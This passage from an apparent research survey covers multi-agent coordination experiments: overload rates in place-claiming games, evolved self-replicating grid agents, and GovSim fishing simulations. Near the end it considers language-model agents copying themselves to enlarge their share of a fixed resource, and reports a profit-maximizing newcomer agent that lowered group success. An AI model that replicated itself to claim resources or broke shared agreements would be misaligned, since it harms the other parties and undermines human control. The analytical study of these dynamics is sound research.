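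The coin-flippers' results hardly depend on the number of places. The binomial formula gives an overload in 32% of rounds with two places and 36% with five. The learning agents' results changed much more. When they could also form groups, they usually split into two groups of three, with one agent left over. Members of a group tended to act together, while the other group tended to do the opposite. Three agents arriving together would overload two places but not five. Without the grouping mechanism, even larger herds could form, which made overloads more common when places were scarce.

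The comparison favors the coin-flipping agents, because Johnson set their coin's odds using the limit, which the other agents could not see. It also does not show how more capable models would behave, since "sophistication" here means variety, learning and grouping.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared larger and smaller commercial models. Three or four agents competed for one or two places and were told the limit. Groups of larger models caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random would have caused one in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places. Other conditions also differed between the runs with larger and smaller models, so model size may not explain the gap.

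The scoring in both studies is another reason for caution. An agent scored a point by trying when there was room or by holding back during an overload, and otherwise lost a point. With three agents and one place, exactly one agent scores whether one or two try, so the group gains nothing by avoiding the overload that occurs when two try. The high overload rates therefore partly reflect what the researchers rewarded, and agents that lost something real in every overload might behave differently.

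### Evolved agents that can multiply

In all of the experiments above, the number of agents could only stay the same or fall. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let populations grow, in some runs to more than 60,000 agents. The agents were tiny neural networks with no memory and no instructions. They moved around a grid, gathered water, energy and a material called biomass, and made slightly altered copies of themselves once they had enough. The total amount of biomass never changed.

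The resources largely determined the number of agents. The researchers started worlds of the same size with between 128 and 8,192 agents, and the populations converged on similar numbers within 50,000 steps. Starting with 64 times as many agents raised the average peak population by only 27%, while placing biomass on eight times as many grid cells more than tripled the peak.

Some populations died out even though no biomass had been destroyed. In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, the agents needed water to live. Those that wandered ashore often could not find their way back, and when they died, their biomass stayed on land, out of reach of the agents in the sea, like lichen under ice. In one run, the population grew quickly on the plentiful biomass in the sea, then shrank as more and more of that biomass ended up on the beach. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

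A compass usually prevented this, because agents that could sense direction evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. After accounting for the compass, populations in a small world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in a world with 16 times the area. Larger populations had more chances to evolve the solution by trial and error before they disappeared.

These agents could multiply but, unlike the language models, could not plan. Agreements would be harder to keep among language models that could also multiply. In GovSim, a limit of 10 tons each preserves the lake's fish with five agents, but ten agents keeping to the same limit would empty the lake in a month. Dividing a fixed 50 tons equally protects the fish but rewards copying. If one of the five agents copies itself once, the pair's combined share rises from 10 tons to 16.7, and each of the other four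 agents' shares drops to 8.3.

In the closest test so far of a growing population, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three simulated months, then added a fifth told to maximize its own profit. The success rate across the three scenarios fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less. If a population doubled every few days, its members would have to persuade as many newcomers as there were existing members at each doubling.
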